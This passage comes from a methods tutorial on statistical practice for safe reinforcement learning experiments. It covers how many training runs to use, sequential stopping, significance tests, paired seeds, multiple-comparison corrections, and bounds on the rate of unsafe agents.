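Small samples understate the spread on average, so the spread implied by the intervals should rise slightly as runs are added. It does if they are t-intervals, but falls steeply if they use the simpler formula. The intervals were therefore probably t-based. Much of the early improvement comes from the t-multiplier, which falls from 12.7 with two runs to 2.8 with five, so a similar improvement would appear on almost any benchmark.

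The averages also combine very different tasks. With two runs, the half-width was 382% on Spider Lift, in which a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. If the average of 90% includes that value, the other seven tasks averaged about 48%. With ten runs, the half-width was around 5% on two navigation tasks but around 30% on Spider Lift and two other tasks. On the hardest tasks it remained near 30% even with 20 runs, because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

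On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, and the next 17 gave different ones. For one normally distributed score, three runs would give a narrower t-interval than 20 only about 3.5% of the time, and this should be even rarer for an average over eight baselines and two measures. It is more likely that runs occasionally fail and none of the first three did.

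Ten runs is a sensible default for estimating an average on tasks like these, but a percentage of the average is an awkward standard of precision for safety. If a method's average cost is 23 and the half-width is 22%, the interval runs from about 18 to 28, which includes the limit of 25. If the average cost is 5, the same percentage gives an interval of about 4 to 6, well below the limit. The number of runs should therefore depend on how close the average cost is to the limit.

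### Why a ranking can take hundreds of runs

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) give a much larger number in *Position*. They argue that reliably identifying the best of several algorithms can take hundreds or thousands of runs per algorithm on every task. They trained each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 small, fast environments, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and treated the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 artificial experiments of each size, from 10 to 1,000 runs, and checked what a researcher would have concluded from each.

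Each algorithm received one score, mostly between 0 and 1, that combined its results across environments. With 100 runs of each algorithm in each environment, the confidence interval for this score was still about 0.15 wide when every environment counted equally. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, narrowing it to 0.05 would take about 900 runs. The interval was wider, at 0.183, when the environments were weighted so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weighting favored it. Researchers must estimate those weights from the same data, which adds uncertainty.

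Intervals must be accurate as well as narrow. Depending on the weighting, the bootstrap intervals needed between 10 and 100 runs per combination to reach their nominal error rate. Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on them with fewer than 100 runs.

This doesn't contradict the CRAX result, because the two studies had different aims. Tomilin and colleagues looked for the point where extra runs barely narrow the interval for one method on one task. They didn't check how often the intervals contained the true average. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once, and the best algorithm's interval not to overlap with any other.

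The correction for many comparisons explains part of the gap. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, Jordan and colleagues divided that 5% across the 112 combinations of algorithm and environment. For normally distributed scores, this raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to about 3.5, so a confidence interval of the same width needs 3.2 times as many runs. The similarity of the algorithms explains much of the rest. Three well-separated algorithms were much easier to rank than three similar ones. By the power formula, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes almost 400 runs per method, even in a simple two-way comparison.

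A table in CRAX also comes close to ranking the algorithms by counting how often each had the highest reward among those within the cost limit. Over 24 combinations of task and difficulty, P3O came first eight times and FOCOPS six. With ten runs per combination, these counts could easily change if the experiment were repeated, so they are weak evidence that P3O is the better algorithm.

Most research groups can't train hundreds of agents per method, especially when each agent is a large language model. Jordan and colleagues therefore suggest making weaker claims about rankings and running more experiments on how an algorithm works. Their example tested whether starting agents in rarely visited places improves their behaviour across a whole maze, using 100 runs in a small environment. A safety researcher could similarly test whether a penalty changes an agent's route past one hazard. The effect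 may be large enough to detect with 10 or 20 runs, though detecting it wouldn't show that the method is safest overall.

### Adding runs until the result is clear

Researchers often don't know the effect size or the spread in advance, so they may train five runs, test for a difference, and train five more if the result isn't significant. This raises the false positive rate, because every extra test is another chance to find a difference by luck, and a lucky result ends the experiment before later runs can correct it. For two equally good methods with normally distributed scores, testing at the 5% level after each of two equal batches gives a false positive about 8% of the time. The rate rises to about 14% with five batches and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% if the researcher keeps adding batches indefinitely.

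The same problem arises without a formal test. Suppose a method's true average cost equals the limit and its costs are spread symmetrically around it. One batch of runs will average below the limit half the time. A researcher who trains up to four batches, and stops as soon as the average of all runs so far is below the limit, will get a passing result 73% of the time.

Even a planned pilot can make this distinction unclear. Colas and colleagues don't say whether their ten runs included the five from the pilot. If so, the second test reused data from a first test that wasn't significant, and its p-value should be given slightly less weight.

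AdaStop, a procedure by Mathieu and colleagues, lets researchers check results repeatedly by planning for those checks in advance. Before starting, they set the batch size $N$, the maximum number of batches $K$ and the total false positive rate $\alpha$. They then run each method $N$ times, and the program calculates the absolute difference between the methods' total scores.

AdaStop shuffles the method labels on the runs and compares the observed difference between the methods with the differences that the shuffles produce. If the methods are equivalent, the true labels are no more likely than the shuffled ones to give a large difference. AdaStop sets the threshold at each look so that at most a share $\alpha/K$ of the shuffles cross it for the first time at that look, which adds up to at most $\alpha$ over all $K$ looks. If the observed difference crosses the threshold, the experiment stops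 with a decision. Otherwise each method gets another $N$ runs, until the $K$ batches are used up.

The early thresholds are strict. With $N = 5$, $K = 6$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, two methods' ten scores can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and $126 \times 0.05/6$ is just over one. AdaStop can therefore stop after the first batch only if the observed difference is the largest of the 126, which means that every run of one method scored higher than every run of the other.

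When there are more than two methods, AdaStop also limits the chance of making even one false claim among all the comparisons. It can require fewer runs than ordinary tests when the difference is large. In a comparison of two algorithms on HalfCheetah, it reached 82% power with an average of 12 runs per method, while ordinary tests needed 15 for 80%. If the methods perform alike, it saves no runs, because it normally continues to its maximum. Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting this maximum, $N \times K$, to at least 30 runs per method, so a researcher must be able to complete that many.

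AdaStop's guarantee strictly covers only the claim that two methods have different distributions of scores. For differences between averages, it holds only approximately, and the approximation improves with larger samples. Mathieu and colleagues tested this with simulated scores, using up to five batches of five. In one case, where two methods had the same average but a tenth of one method's runs scored far from the rest, AdaStop reported a difference up to 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This matters for safety because a training method that usually works but occasionally produces a dangerous agent has this kind of distribution.

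Stopping early also reduces the chance of seeing a dangerous agent. If 5% of the agents a method produces are dangerous, there is a 77% chance that the first five runs include none of them, and by then the averages may already differ enough to end the experiment. A researcher who also wants to report how often training produces a dangerous agent should set a minimum number of runs for that purpose and complete them all, even if fewer are enough to compare the averages.

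## Statistical tests for comparing trained models

Statistical tests help a researcher decide whether methods differ or whether the seeds alone could explain the gap in their run-level scores, but the tests do not all compare the same thing. In the ten-run example, method A's costs were 18, 20, 21, 22 and 44, and method B's were 23, 24, 24, 25 and 26. The p-value for these costs is 0.15, 0.91 or 1, depending on the test.

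### What a p-value measures

A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the methods do not differ in some specified way. The researcher calculates a statistic, such as the difference between the two averages, and then the p-value, which is the probability of getting a value at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the difference statistically significant.

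A one-sided test counts extreme values in only one direction. This often halves the p-value, so the researcher must choose the direction before seeing the results. A one-sided test for lower cost cannot detect that a new method is more dangerous than the old one.

The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 safety techniques, of which 100 reduce mean cost by one standard deviation across runs and 900 have no effect. With five runs per method and a significance threshold of 5%, a t-test detects about 27% of the real effects, or 27 techniques. It also gives false positives for about 5% of the ineffective techniques, or 45. About 63% of the 72 significant results are therefore false positives.

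### Comparing averages

Welch's t-test divides the difference between the two averages by its estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

Its null hypothesis is that the methods have the same true average. The researcher compares $t$ with a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom, which determine how heavy its tails are, come from the formula

$$\nu \approx \frac{(s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2)^2}{\dfrac{(s_1^2/n_1)^2}{n_1-1} + \dfrac{(s_2^2/n_2)^2}{n_2-1}}.$$

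The test assumes independent runs and roughly normal scores. Unlike the ordinary t-test, it does not assume that both methods have the same standard deviation. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it on ten independent runs per method because the variances are unequal in several environments.

The averages for A and B differ by 0.6 and the standard error is 4.8, so $t$ is 0.12. With 4.1 degrees of freedom, $p$ is about 0.91. The run at 44 raises A's average to about B's level and accounts for most of the standard error.

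### Comparing ranks

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It compares every run of A with every run of B, and its statistic $U$ is the number of pairs in which A's run has the higher cost, with ties counting as half. Five runs of each method make 25 pairs. A's run at 44 is higher than all five of B's runs, and A's other four are lower than all of them, so $U$ is 5. If both methods had the same cost distribution, the expected value of $U$ would be 12.5.

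There are 252 ways to assign ten ranks to two groups of five. In 19 of them $U$ is 5 or less, and in another 19 it is 20 or more. The two-sided p-value is therefore $38/252 \approx 0.15$, ignoring the tie between B's two runs at 24.

The null hypothesis is that both methods have the same distribution of scores, but the test mainly detects whether a random run of A is more likely than not to have a higher cost than a random run of B. Here, the estimated probability of a higher cost for A is $5/25$, or 20%. The test compares medians only if the two distributions have the same shape and spread, although researchers often describe it as a comparison of medians.

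*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), which compares ways for an agent to learn from an existing controller, uses the test on 50 to 100 runs per method. Some of its runs crash early and leave a long tail of low returns, which a rank-based test can handle. This robustness is also a weakness for safety, because $U$ would still be 5 if A's worst run had a cost of 27 or 4,400 instead of 44.

### Relabelling and resampling runs

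A permutation test, the basis of AdaStop, reassigns the method labels in every possible way and calculates how often the difference between the methods' average scores is at least as large as the observed one. The null hypothesis is again that both methods have the same score distribution. The test requires independent runs but not normally distributed scores.

For A and B, the permutation p-value is exactly 1. The group with the run at 44 always has the higher total, and A already combines that run with the four lowest of the other nine, so no relabelling can produce a smaller difference.

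A bootstrap interval test rejects the null hypothesis of equal averages if the 95% bootstrap interval for their difference excludes zero. It assumes that each method has enough runs to represent its distribution, which is doubtful with five.

| Test | What it compares | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Welch | True averages | $p \approx 0.91$ |
| Mann-Whitney | Chance that a run of one method has a higher cost than a run of the other | $p \approx 0.15$ |
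| Permutation, using the difference in averages | Whole distributions, through their averages | $p = 1$ |
| Bootstrap interval | True averages | About −5 to +10, includes zero |

The Mann-Whitney p-value is much lower than Welch's because four of A's runs had a lower cost than every run of B. The Mann-Whitney test uses ranks, which reflect that pattern, while Welch's test compares averages, where A's one bad run cancels it. A researcher should decide which comparison matters before calculating either p-value.

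None of these results shows that the methods are equally safe. The Welch 95% confidence interval for A's average cost minus B's runs from −12.7 to +13.9, so A could be much safer or much more dangerous on average. Five runs per method are too few for the Mann-Whitney test to detect most differences. A also produced an agent with a cost of 44, which is the most worrying result in the data, and neither test addresses it.

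### The smallest possible p-value

Exact tests count arrangements, so a small experiment can produce only a few p-values. With $n$ runs per method and no ties, the smallest two-sided value for the Mann-Whitney and permutation tests is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}.$$

An exact permutation test on unpaired runs gives its smallest p-value when every run of one method scores higher than every run of the other. If the runs form matched pairs, an exact test considers every combination of signs for the pairs' differences. With $n$ pairs there are $2^n$ combinations, so the smallest two-sided p-value is $2/2^n$.

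| Runs per method | Separate runs | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.0006 | 0.016 |

With three separate runs per method or five matched pairs, a difference cannot reach the usual significance threshold even if one method wins every comparison. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore reports no significance test for a benchmark on which each method had only four or five runs.

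Even the lowest p-value an experiment's design allows can be weak evidence. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a study of safe reinforcement learning with vision-and-language models, compares five runs of its method with three runs of each baseline. A one-sided test of that size cannot give a p-value below $1/56 \approx 0.018$. The study describes this value as a structural floor, the strongest result possible with that number of seeds. If the method and a baseline were identical, every run of the method would still outperform every baseline run in one of 56 such experiments on average.

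With so few runs, the averaging window can also determine whether a result is significant. Tetteh and Fleming compared five runs of their method with three runs of a variant that replaced the vision-and-language signal. Averaged over the last ten epochs, their method's cost was 24.2 lower, with a Welch p-value of 0.034. At the final epoch, the difference was nearly the same, at 23.3, but the Welch p-value was 0.13. The one-sided permutation p-value rose only from 1/56 to 2/56.

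### Simulations with known answers

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) measured how often each test gives a wrong answer. They simulated the score of each run by drawing from normal, log-normal (long tail on one side) and bimodal (two peaks) distributions. To count false positives, they gave the score distributions of both algorithms the same mean, or the same median for rank-based tests, and used a significance threshold of 5%.

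| Simulated scores | False positives with Welch | False positives with Mann-Whitney |
|---|---|---|
| Both bimodal, one twice as spread out | Slightly above 5% with fewer than ten runs | Above 10% at every sample size |
| Both log-normal, one twice as spread out | About 7%, even with 50 runs | At most 5% with more than ten runs |
| Normal against log-normal, the latter twice as spread out | About 10%, even with many runs | Very high |

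When the Mann-Whitney test compares a skewed distribution with a symmetric one that has the same median, its false positive rate rises with the number of runs. Methods with equal medians may not each have a 50% chance of the higher score, and the test detects a departure from 50% more often in a larger sample. These detections are false positives only if the researcher wanted to compare medians. The problem matters for safety experiments because a method may have a low safety cost in most runs and a very high one in a few.

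Colas and colleagues then shifted one distribution to measure power. The table gives the power to detect a true difference of one standard deviation between two normal distributions.

| Runs per method | Welch | Mann-Whitney | Permutation | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 0% | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 27% | 21% | 30% | 46% |
| 10 | 55% | 51% | 56% | 65% |
| 20 | 86% | 86% | 87% | 89% |

The bootstrap test's high power with few runs is misleading because the test also produces many false positives. Its false positive rate came close to 5% only with more than 40 runs, and Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50.

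They also advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, but the problem probably lies more in their program than in the method. With three runs per method, an exact two-sided test cannot reject at the 5% level, yet theirs did so in 25% of the experiments. Their program probably didn't count relabellings that tie with the observed difference. A test that counts them keeps its false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size, provided the null hypothesis is that the methods' results have identical distributions.

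To check the tests on real agents, Colas and colleagues trained SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah, 192 times each. SAC's average return was 0.93 standard deviations higher than TD3's. They drew small samples from these runs and recorded how often each test found the difference. They write that tests of averages need 10 to 15 runs for 80% power and tests of medians need 15 to 20.

However, the table's column headings appear to be swapped. The t-test columns show zero power with two runs, as the rank-based tests do in all the paper's other tables. With the headings corrected, Welch's test has 64% power with ten runs, 78% with 15 and 84% with 20, so it is Welch's test, which compares averages, that needs 15 to 20 runs.

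They recommend Welch's test overall, with a stricter significance threshold such as 0.01 if the scores may not be normally distributed. This is sensible for comparing average costs, although the stricter threshold requires more runs. The bimodal distribution in their simulations splits runs evenly between its two peaks, so the simulations provide little evidence of how the test would perform on a method that produces one dangerous agent in 20.

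### When a shared seed makes a pair

Researchers often train both methods with the same list of seeds. If sharing a seed makes two runs similar, they can analyse the difference within each pair, $D_i = A_i - B_i$. The paired t-test uses

$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{n}}$$

with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, where $\bar{D}$ and $s_D$ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences. Its null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero, and it assumes independent and roughly normal differences. The sign-flip test replaces normality with the assumption that, under the null hypothesis, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. For pairs of yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether each agent met the cost limit, McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the outcomes differ.

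Pairing helps if the two scores in a pair tend to be high or low together. If both methods have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation within pairs is $\rho$, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}.$$

With $\sigma = 10$ and five pairs, the standard error of the mean difference is 6.3 when $\rho$ is 0 and 2.8 when $\rho$ is 0.8. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) also finds, in a simulated economy, that pairing reduces variance only when the correlation is positive.

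With few runs, a slight correlation between paired results is not enough to narrow the confidence interval, because pairing halves the degrees of freedom. With five pairs, they fall from eight to four, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.31 to 2.78. The paired interval is narrower than the unpaired one only if $1-\rho$ is below $(2.31/2.78)^2 \approx 0.69$, so the correlation $\rho$ must exceed about 0.31. With ten pairs, it must exceed about 0.14.

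Colas and colleagues treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired, whereas Patterson and colleagues recommend pairing them and explain how. If the whole program uses a single random number generator, two agents can start in different positions even though they share a seed. For example, an agent with a larger neural network uses more random numbers to set its starting weights, which changes the numbers the environment draws next. Using separate generators for the agent and the environment lets both agents face the same starting positions and random events.

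Even when paired runs share a seed, small differences can grow during training until little correlation remains. When Tetteh and Fleming trained agents twice with the same seeds and settings, the results differed considerably, so a shared seed does not guarantee that runs of different methods will be correlated. Pairing is more credible if both methods start from the same partly trained network and train only briefly afterward. Researchers should choose the paired or unpaired test before seeing the results, because they could otherwise pick whichever gives the lower p-value.

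### Which population a test describes

A test can treat seeds, episodes or tasks as its observations, and this choice determines what its result applies to. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce *PowerZooJax*, a set of simulated tasks in running electricity grids, and train each learning method with five seeds. To compare methods, they match episodes by seed and episode number and flip the sign of each episode's difference separately.

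In one task, five generating companies bid in an electricity market. Those trained by reinforcement learning earned £395,030 a day on average, while a fixed strategy with a moderate markup earned £302,972. With 30 episodes for each of five seeds, a paired test used 150 pairs and gave a p-value below 0.0001. However, the 95% interval across the five training runs was £291,174 to £499,652, which includes the fixed strategy's average.

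The results concern different populations, so they do not conflict. The episode-level test shows that these five sets of trained companies would probably earn more on average than the fixed strategy over further days of the same kind. But the test flips the sign of each of a run's 30 differences separately, which treats them as independent even though they share a trained policy. Its result therefore does not extend to new training runs.

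To test the training method, a researcher would average each run's episodes or flip all 30 of a run's signs together. With five runs, there are only 32 possible sign combinations, so the minimum p-value is 0.0625. The width of the published interval implies a t-test p-value of roughly 0.2. Pan and colleagues therefore have good evidence about their trained agents but only weak evidence that retraining would usually outperform the fixed strategy. They apply the test to each task's main performance measure, such as profit or operating cost, and report most violation rates without a test.

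Pooling seeds and tasks causes a similar problem. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) compares agents on 12 Atari games with ten seeds each, and counts how many of the 120 pairs the new agent wins. Suppose the new agent wins every pair in seven games and loses every pair in the other five. A one-sided sign test on 70 wins out of 120 gives a p-value of about 0.04. Treating each game as one observation gives seven wins out of 12 and a p-value of 0.39. The pooled result is therefore weak evidence that the agent would do better on a new game.

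*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), a study of language models that learn from rewards shown in their prompts, tests for differences across 40 tasks. It averages three seeds on each task and pairs the averages by task. This suits a claim about similar tasks, but a claim that the result would hold on the same 40 tasks with new seeds would need more than three seeds per task.

*The Latent Bridge* (2026), which tests game-playing agents, counts three seeds with four episodes each as 12 observations. The agents always choose the highest-scoring action, so the four episodes from a seed are often identical and add no information. The study also uses Welch's test when both sets of scores vary and the Mann-Whitney test when only one does, so the scores determine which hypothesis it tests.

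### Many tasks and many methods

Testing many tasks raises the false positive rate, just as testing after every batch of runs does. Across eight independent tasks, two equally good methods have a 34% chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests $m$, as Jordan and colleagues did. Holm's method keeps the same overall error rate but rejects at least as many null hypotheses. The researcher sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and rejects them in order for as long as

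$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha}{m-j+1}.$$

Holm's method compares p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04 with thresholds of 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, respectively. It rejects the null hypothesis for 0.004 and 0.015, then stops at 0.03 because that exceeds 0.025. The Bonferroni method uses 0.0125 as the threshold for all four, so it rejects the null hypothesis only for 0.004.

Whether a difference is significant after correction for multiple comparisons depends on which tests the researcher groups together. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* corrects separately for each baseline across ten environments, so the lowest p-value in each group must be at most 0.005. A single correction for all 30 tests would lower that threshold to 0.0017. Separate corrections are reasonable if the researcher is asking a separate question about each baseline, but they do not keep the chance of at least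 one false positive across all 30 tests to 5%.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models with random rewards, applies Holm's method within seven groups of tests and then across all 290 tests. According to the paper, this correction does not account for earlier choices of procedure and hypothesis. For one experiment, the study specified a separate group of six tests before the formal runs, which protects better because the results could not influence which tests were chosen.

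Results also need enough runs to be able to pass a correction for multiple comparisons. *Seeing Before Colliding* reports eight main comparisons with a minimum possible p-value of 0.018. Holm's method would require the smallest p-value to be at most 0.00625, so none of the comparisons could have passed, however large the effects were. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) has seven matched seeds, and one of its p-values is 0.016, the minimum for that design, because the new method scored lower than the alternative with all seven seeds. The study does not correct its p-values, and even this result would fail Holm's correction in a group of four or more tests.

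The same problem arises when researchers compare two learning curves at every evaluation. Suppose they decide beforehand to report a difference if at least 50 of 100 evaluations show one. At the 5% significance level, they should expect five false positives, so the chance of 50 or more is at most $5/50 = 0.10$, even if neighbouring evaluations are correlated. Colas and colleagues therefore halve the significance level for each evaluation to 0.025, which reduces that maximum to 0.05.

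Patterson and colleagues suggest making fewer comparisons. To evaluate a new way of storing experience, a researcher could add it to two existing algorithms and compare each modified algorithm with its original. This takes two tests, while comparing every pair of the four versions takes six. A safety researcher could choose one hazard and one baseline in advance and describe the other comparisons as exploratory. Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real increases in danger harder to detect, so a paper should not present a task as safe just because its corrected p-value exceeds 0.05.

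### Intervals for the difference

Patterson and colleagues prefer a confidence interval for the difference between methods to a significance test, because the interval also shows how large the difference may be. With enough runs, a test can detect a difference too small to matter. In another *PowerZooJax* task, a constrained learning method lost 0.0020 megawatts more power than a simple control rule. The p-value was below 0.0001, but the difference was only 1% of the total loss.

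They also warn that many readers misinterpret p-values, citing simulations in which, under plausible assumptions, as many as 26% of findings with a p-value near 0.05 were false.

Comparing two models requires a confidence interval for the difference between their averages. If the models' separate 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant, but it can also be significant when they do overlap. With equal standard errors and independent runs, the separate intervals stop overlapping only when the difference reaches about 3.9 standard errors of one average, whereas a direct comparison needs about 2.8 standard errors. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, two algorithms have nearly indistinguishable learning curves early in training, but a plot of the difference makes the comparison clearer.

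Replacing tests with intervals does not solve the problems of small samples. Checking whether a 95% interval excludes zero is equivalent to a test at the 5% level and relies on the same assumptions. When Colas and colleagues compared DDPG with itself, the bootstrap interval for the difference in return was 259 to 1,564, which was as misleading as the p-value.

Tests also have advantages. An exact permutation test has a known error rate even with few runs, and methods for correcting multiple comparisons work directly with p-values. Fixing the test's decision rule in advance also makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result.

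It is usually best to report both a p-value and an interval. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for methods that attack groups of agents. In one comparison, the new attack raised safety cost by 9.60 more than the baseline attack, with a 95% interval of 2.36 to 16.84 and a one-sided p-value of 0.011. The p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an increase this large, and the interval means that the true increase could be as small as about 2 or as large as about 17.

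## Testing whether trained agents are safe

To test whether a method is safe, researchers compare its costs with a limit, because comparing two methods with each other doesn't show whether either one is safe. The claim "mean cost was below 25" can refer to the average over all runs, the average within each run or the cost of each episode.

### Three readings of one limit

Let $X_{ik}$ be the cost of episode $k$ in run $i$, and let $S_i$ be that run's average. The three readings are

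$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i < d, \qquad S_i < d \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad X_{ik} < d \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and } k.$$

Each condition implies the one to its left, but not the reverse. In the ten-run example, B passes on the mean, at 24.4, and A fails, at exactly 25. But four of A's runs are below 25, compared with three of B's. Neither method passes in every run, and A has the worst run, at 44. A paper should specify whether a cost equal to the limit counts as safe, because if it does, A also passes on the mean and each method has four safe runs.

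The usual constraint, $J_C(\pi) \le d$, applies to one policy, so it corresponds to the middle reading. An average over runs doesn't describe any individual agent.

Even the middle reading permits very bad episodes, since a policy with an average cost of 25 can have a cost of 100 or more in up to a quarter of its episodes. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constraints on expected cost as the standard way to specify safety, but also mentions limits on the probability of a high cost and on CVaR.

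With a limit of zero, the three readings are equivalent, because non-negative costs can average zero only if all of them are zero. Wagner and colleagues use this limit and argue that no catastrophic failure is acceptable. When they raised the limit for the existing methods from 0 to 15, agents on the easier tasks became much less safe but earned hardly any more reward. On the harder tasks, no method came close to a perfect safety record even with a limit of zero, so researchers still need to measure how often agents fail.

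### Counting unsafe runs

Suppose every training run has the same probability $p$ of producing an unsafe agent, and $k$ of $n$ runs did so. The Clopper-Pearson method gives an exact upper bound on $p$. It is the value at which $k$ or fewer unsafe runs would occur with probability $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = \alpha.$$

If no run was unsafe, the bound reduces to $p = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$. For ten runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, it is $1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$, so ten safe runs are compatible with up to a 26% chance that the next run produces an unsafe agent.

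| Runs | Upper bound with no unsafe run | Upper bound with one unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |

These are one-sided 95% bounds. For one unsafe run in five, the two-sided 95% interval is 0.5% to 72%. If a cost of exactly 25 is acceptable, this interval applies to both A and B, because A's cost of 44 and B's cost of 26 each count as one unsafe run.

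The same formula applies to the episodes of one frozen agent. If 1,000 independent episodes contain no violation, the agent's violation rate is probably below 0.3%. But we can infer little from this bound about the violation rate of an agent produced by the next training run.

In the lane-keeping task of Yun and colleagues, a baseline with a heavy penalty for leaving the lane had no violations in ten runs of 1,000 episodes each. The upper bound on the chance that an eleventh run would fail the same 1,000-episode test is still 26%. Treating the episodes as 10,000 independent trials would give a bound of 0.03% on the chance of a violation per episode. Their new method also had no violations, so the counts alone can't distinguish the two, but they prove that the new method's corrections keep the vehicle safe if their model of its motion is accurate. In a second task, where a drone flies a loop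 under a three-metre ceiling, the penalised baseline broke the limit in about 0.1% of episodes and the new method never did.

### Choosing the number of evaluation episodes

*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns et al., 2025) presents a tool that runs repeated simulated episodes to estimate how a frozen agent behaves. The user can fix the number of episodes or the running time and accept the resulting confidence interval, or set the required precision and let the program add episodes until the interval is narrow enough. By default, the program aims for an error of at most 5% of the estimate, with 95% confidence.

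The tool selects a statistical method according to the kind of outcome. Gros and colleagues call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as promised, whatever the distribution. Clopper-Pearson is sound for yes-or-no outcomes such as collisions. For an outcome that always lies between $a$ and $b$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of episodes in advance:

$$k \ge \frac{(b-a)^2\ln(2/\kappa)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

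where $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error and $\kappa$ is the chance of exceeding it. If an episode's cost can't exceed 100, estimating the average to within 2.5 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 episodes. If the cost can reach 1,000, it takes about 295,000. For outcomes with no known bound, the tool has no sound method.

Sound methods usually need more episodes. In the experiments of Gros and colleagues, Clopper-Pearson needed about twice as many. The tool uses sound methods only on request. For a yes-or-no outcome, it defaults to the normal interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If no accident occurs, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width.

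This happened when they tested an agent on a small grid with moving obstacles. The collision probability estimate met the program's precision requirement after 1,000 episodes, and the published interval is 0.0 to 0.0. With no collisions in 1,000 episodes, the exact upper bound would still have been about 0.3%. The test continued because another measure needed 249,000 episodes, so the final evidence was much stronger. Someone who measured only collisions would have stopped at 1,000 episodes and reported zero risk.

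For rare accidents, it is better to base the number of test episodes on the highest acceptable accident rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 episodes with no accidents, or about 4,700 with one. As with training runs, the researcher should fix the number of episodes before testing.

### Why a non-significant increase is not evidence of safety

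Suppose a baseline has an average cost of 18 and a new method 19, both with a standard deviation of 5. Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.66 for the increase with ten runs per method, and 0.76 with five. The smaller experiment leaves more uncertainty about the change in cost, even though its p-value looks more reassuring. Its 95% interval is −6.3 to +8.3, compared with −3.7 to +5.7 for the larger one.

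If researchers accepted a non-significant increase as proof of safety, they could obtain that proof by training fewer agents. They can avoid this problem by reversing the null hypothesis, so that they assume the method is unsafe and claim safety only if the data contradict that assumption. Training fewer agents then makes safety harder to establish.

To show that a method's true average cost is below the limit, the researcher takes $\mu \ge d$ as the null hypothesis and rejects it if

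$$M + t_{0.95}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} < d,$$

where $t_{0.95}$ is 2.13 for five runs and 1.83 for ten. The new method's upper bound is 23.8 with five runs and 21.9 with ten, so it passes in both cases. B's bound is 25.5, so it fails. The test assumes roughly normal scores and covers only the average, so it doesn't replace the count of unsafe runs.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) applies the same principle to individual policies. The user sets a minimum performance and the largest acceptable probability of proposing a policy that falls short of it. The paper calls versions of the method that rely on a t-test or a bootstrap only "semi-safe". It also treats "this policy is safe" as a statement about what the data justify believing, a useful caution because the same policy can pass on one dataset and fail on another.

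Testing several candidates creates a multiple comparisons problem. *CSPI-MT* (2024), a method for choosing the threshold of a decision rule, selects candidates on one part of the data and tests them on the rest, using stricter bounds when it tests more than one.

A researcher who claims that a method is safe on all eight tasks of a benchmark needs no correction for multiple tests if the method must pass a separate 5% test on every task. The researcher would make a false claim only if the method passed the test on a task where it is unsafe, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

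### Showing that a new method is not much worse

Sometimes the baseline is already acceptable, and the researcher wants to show that a faster or more capable method doesn't raise cost by an important amount. A non-inferiority test uses a margin $\Delta$, the smallest increase that would matter. Its null hypothesis is that the new method's true average cost is higher by at least $\Delta$. The researcher rejects this if

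$$(M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}) + t_{0.95}\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{new}}^2}{n} + \frac{s_{\text{old}}^2}{n}} < \Delta.$$

With averages of 18 and 19 and a margin of 5, the left side is 4.9 for ten runs per method and 6.9 for five, so only the larger experiment establishes non-inferiority. If the methods are truly equal, 80% power requires about $12.4\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ runs per method, which is 13 for a margin of 5 and 50 for a margin of 2.5.

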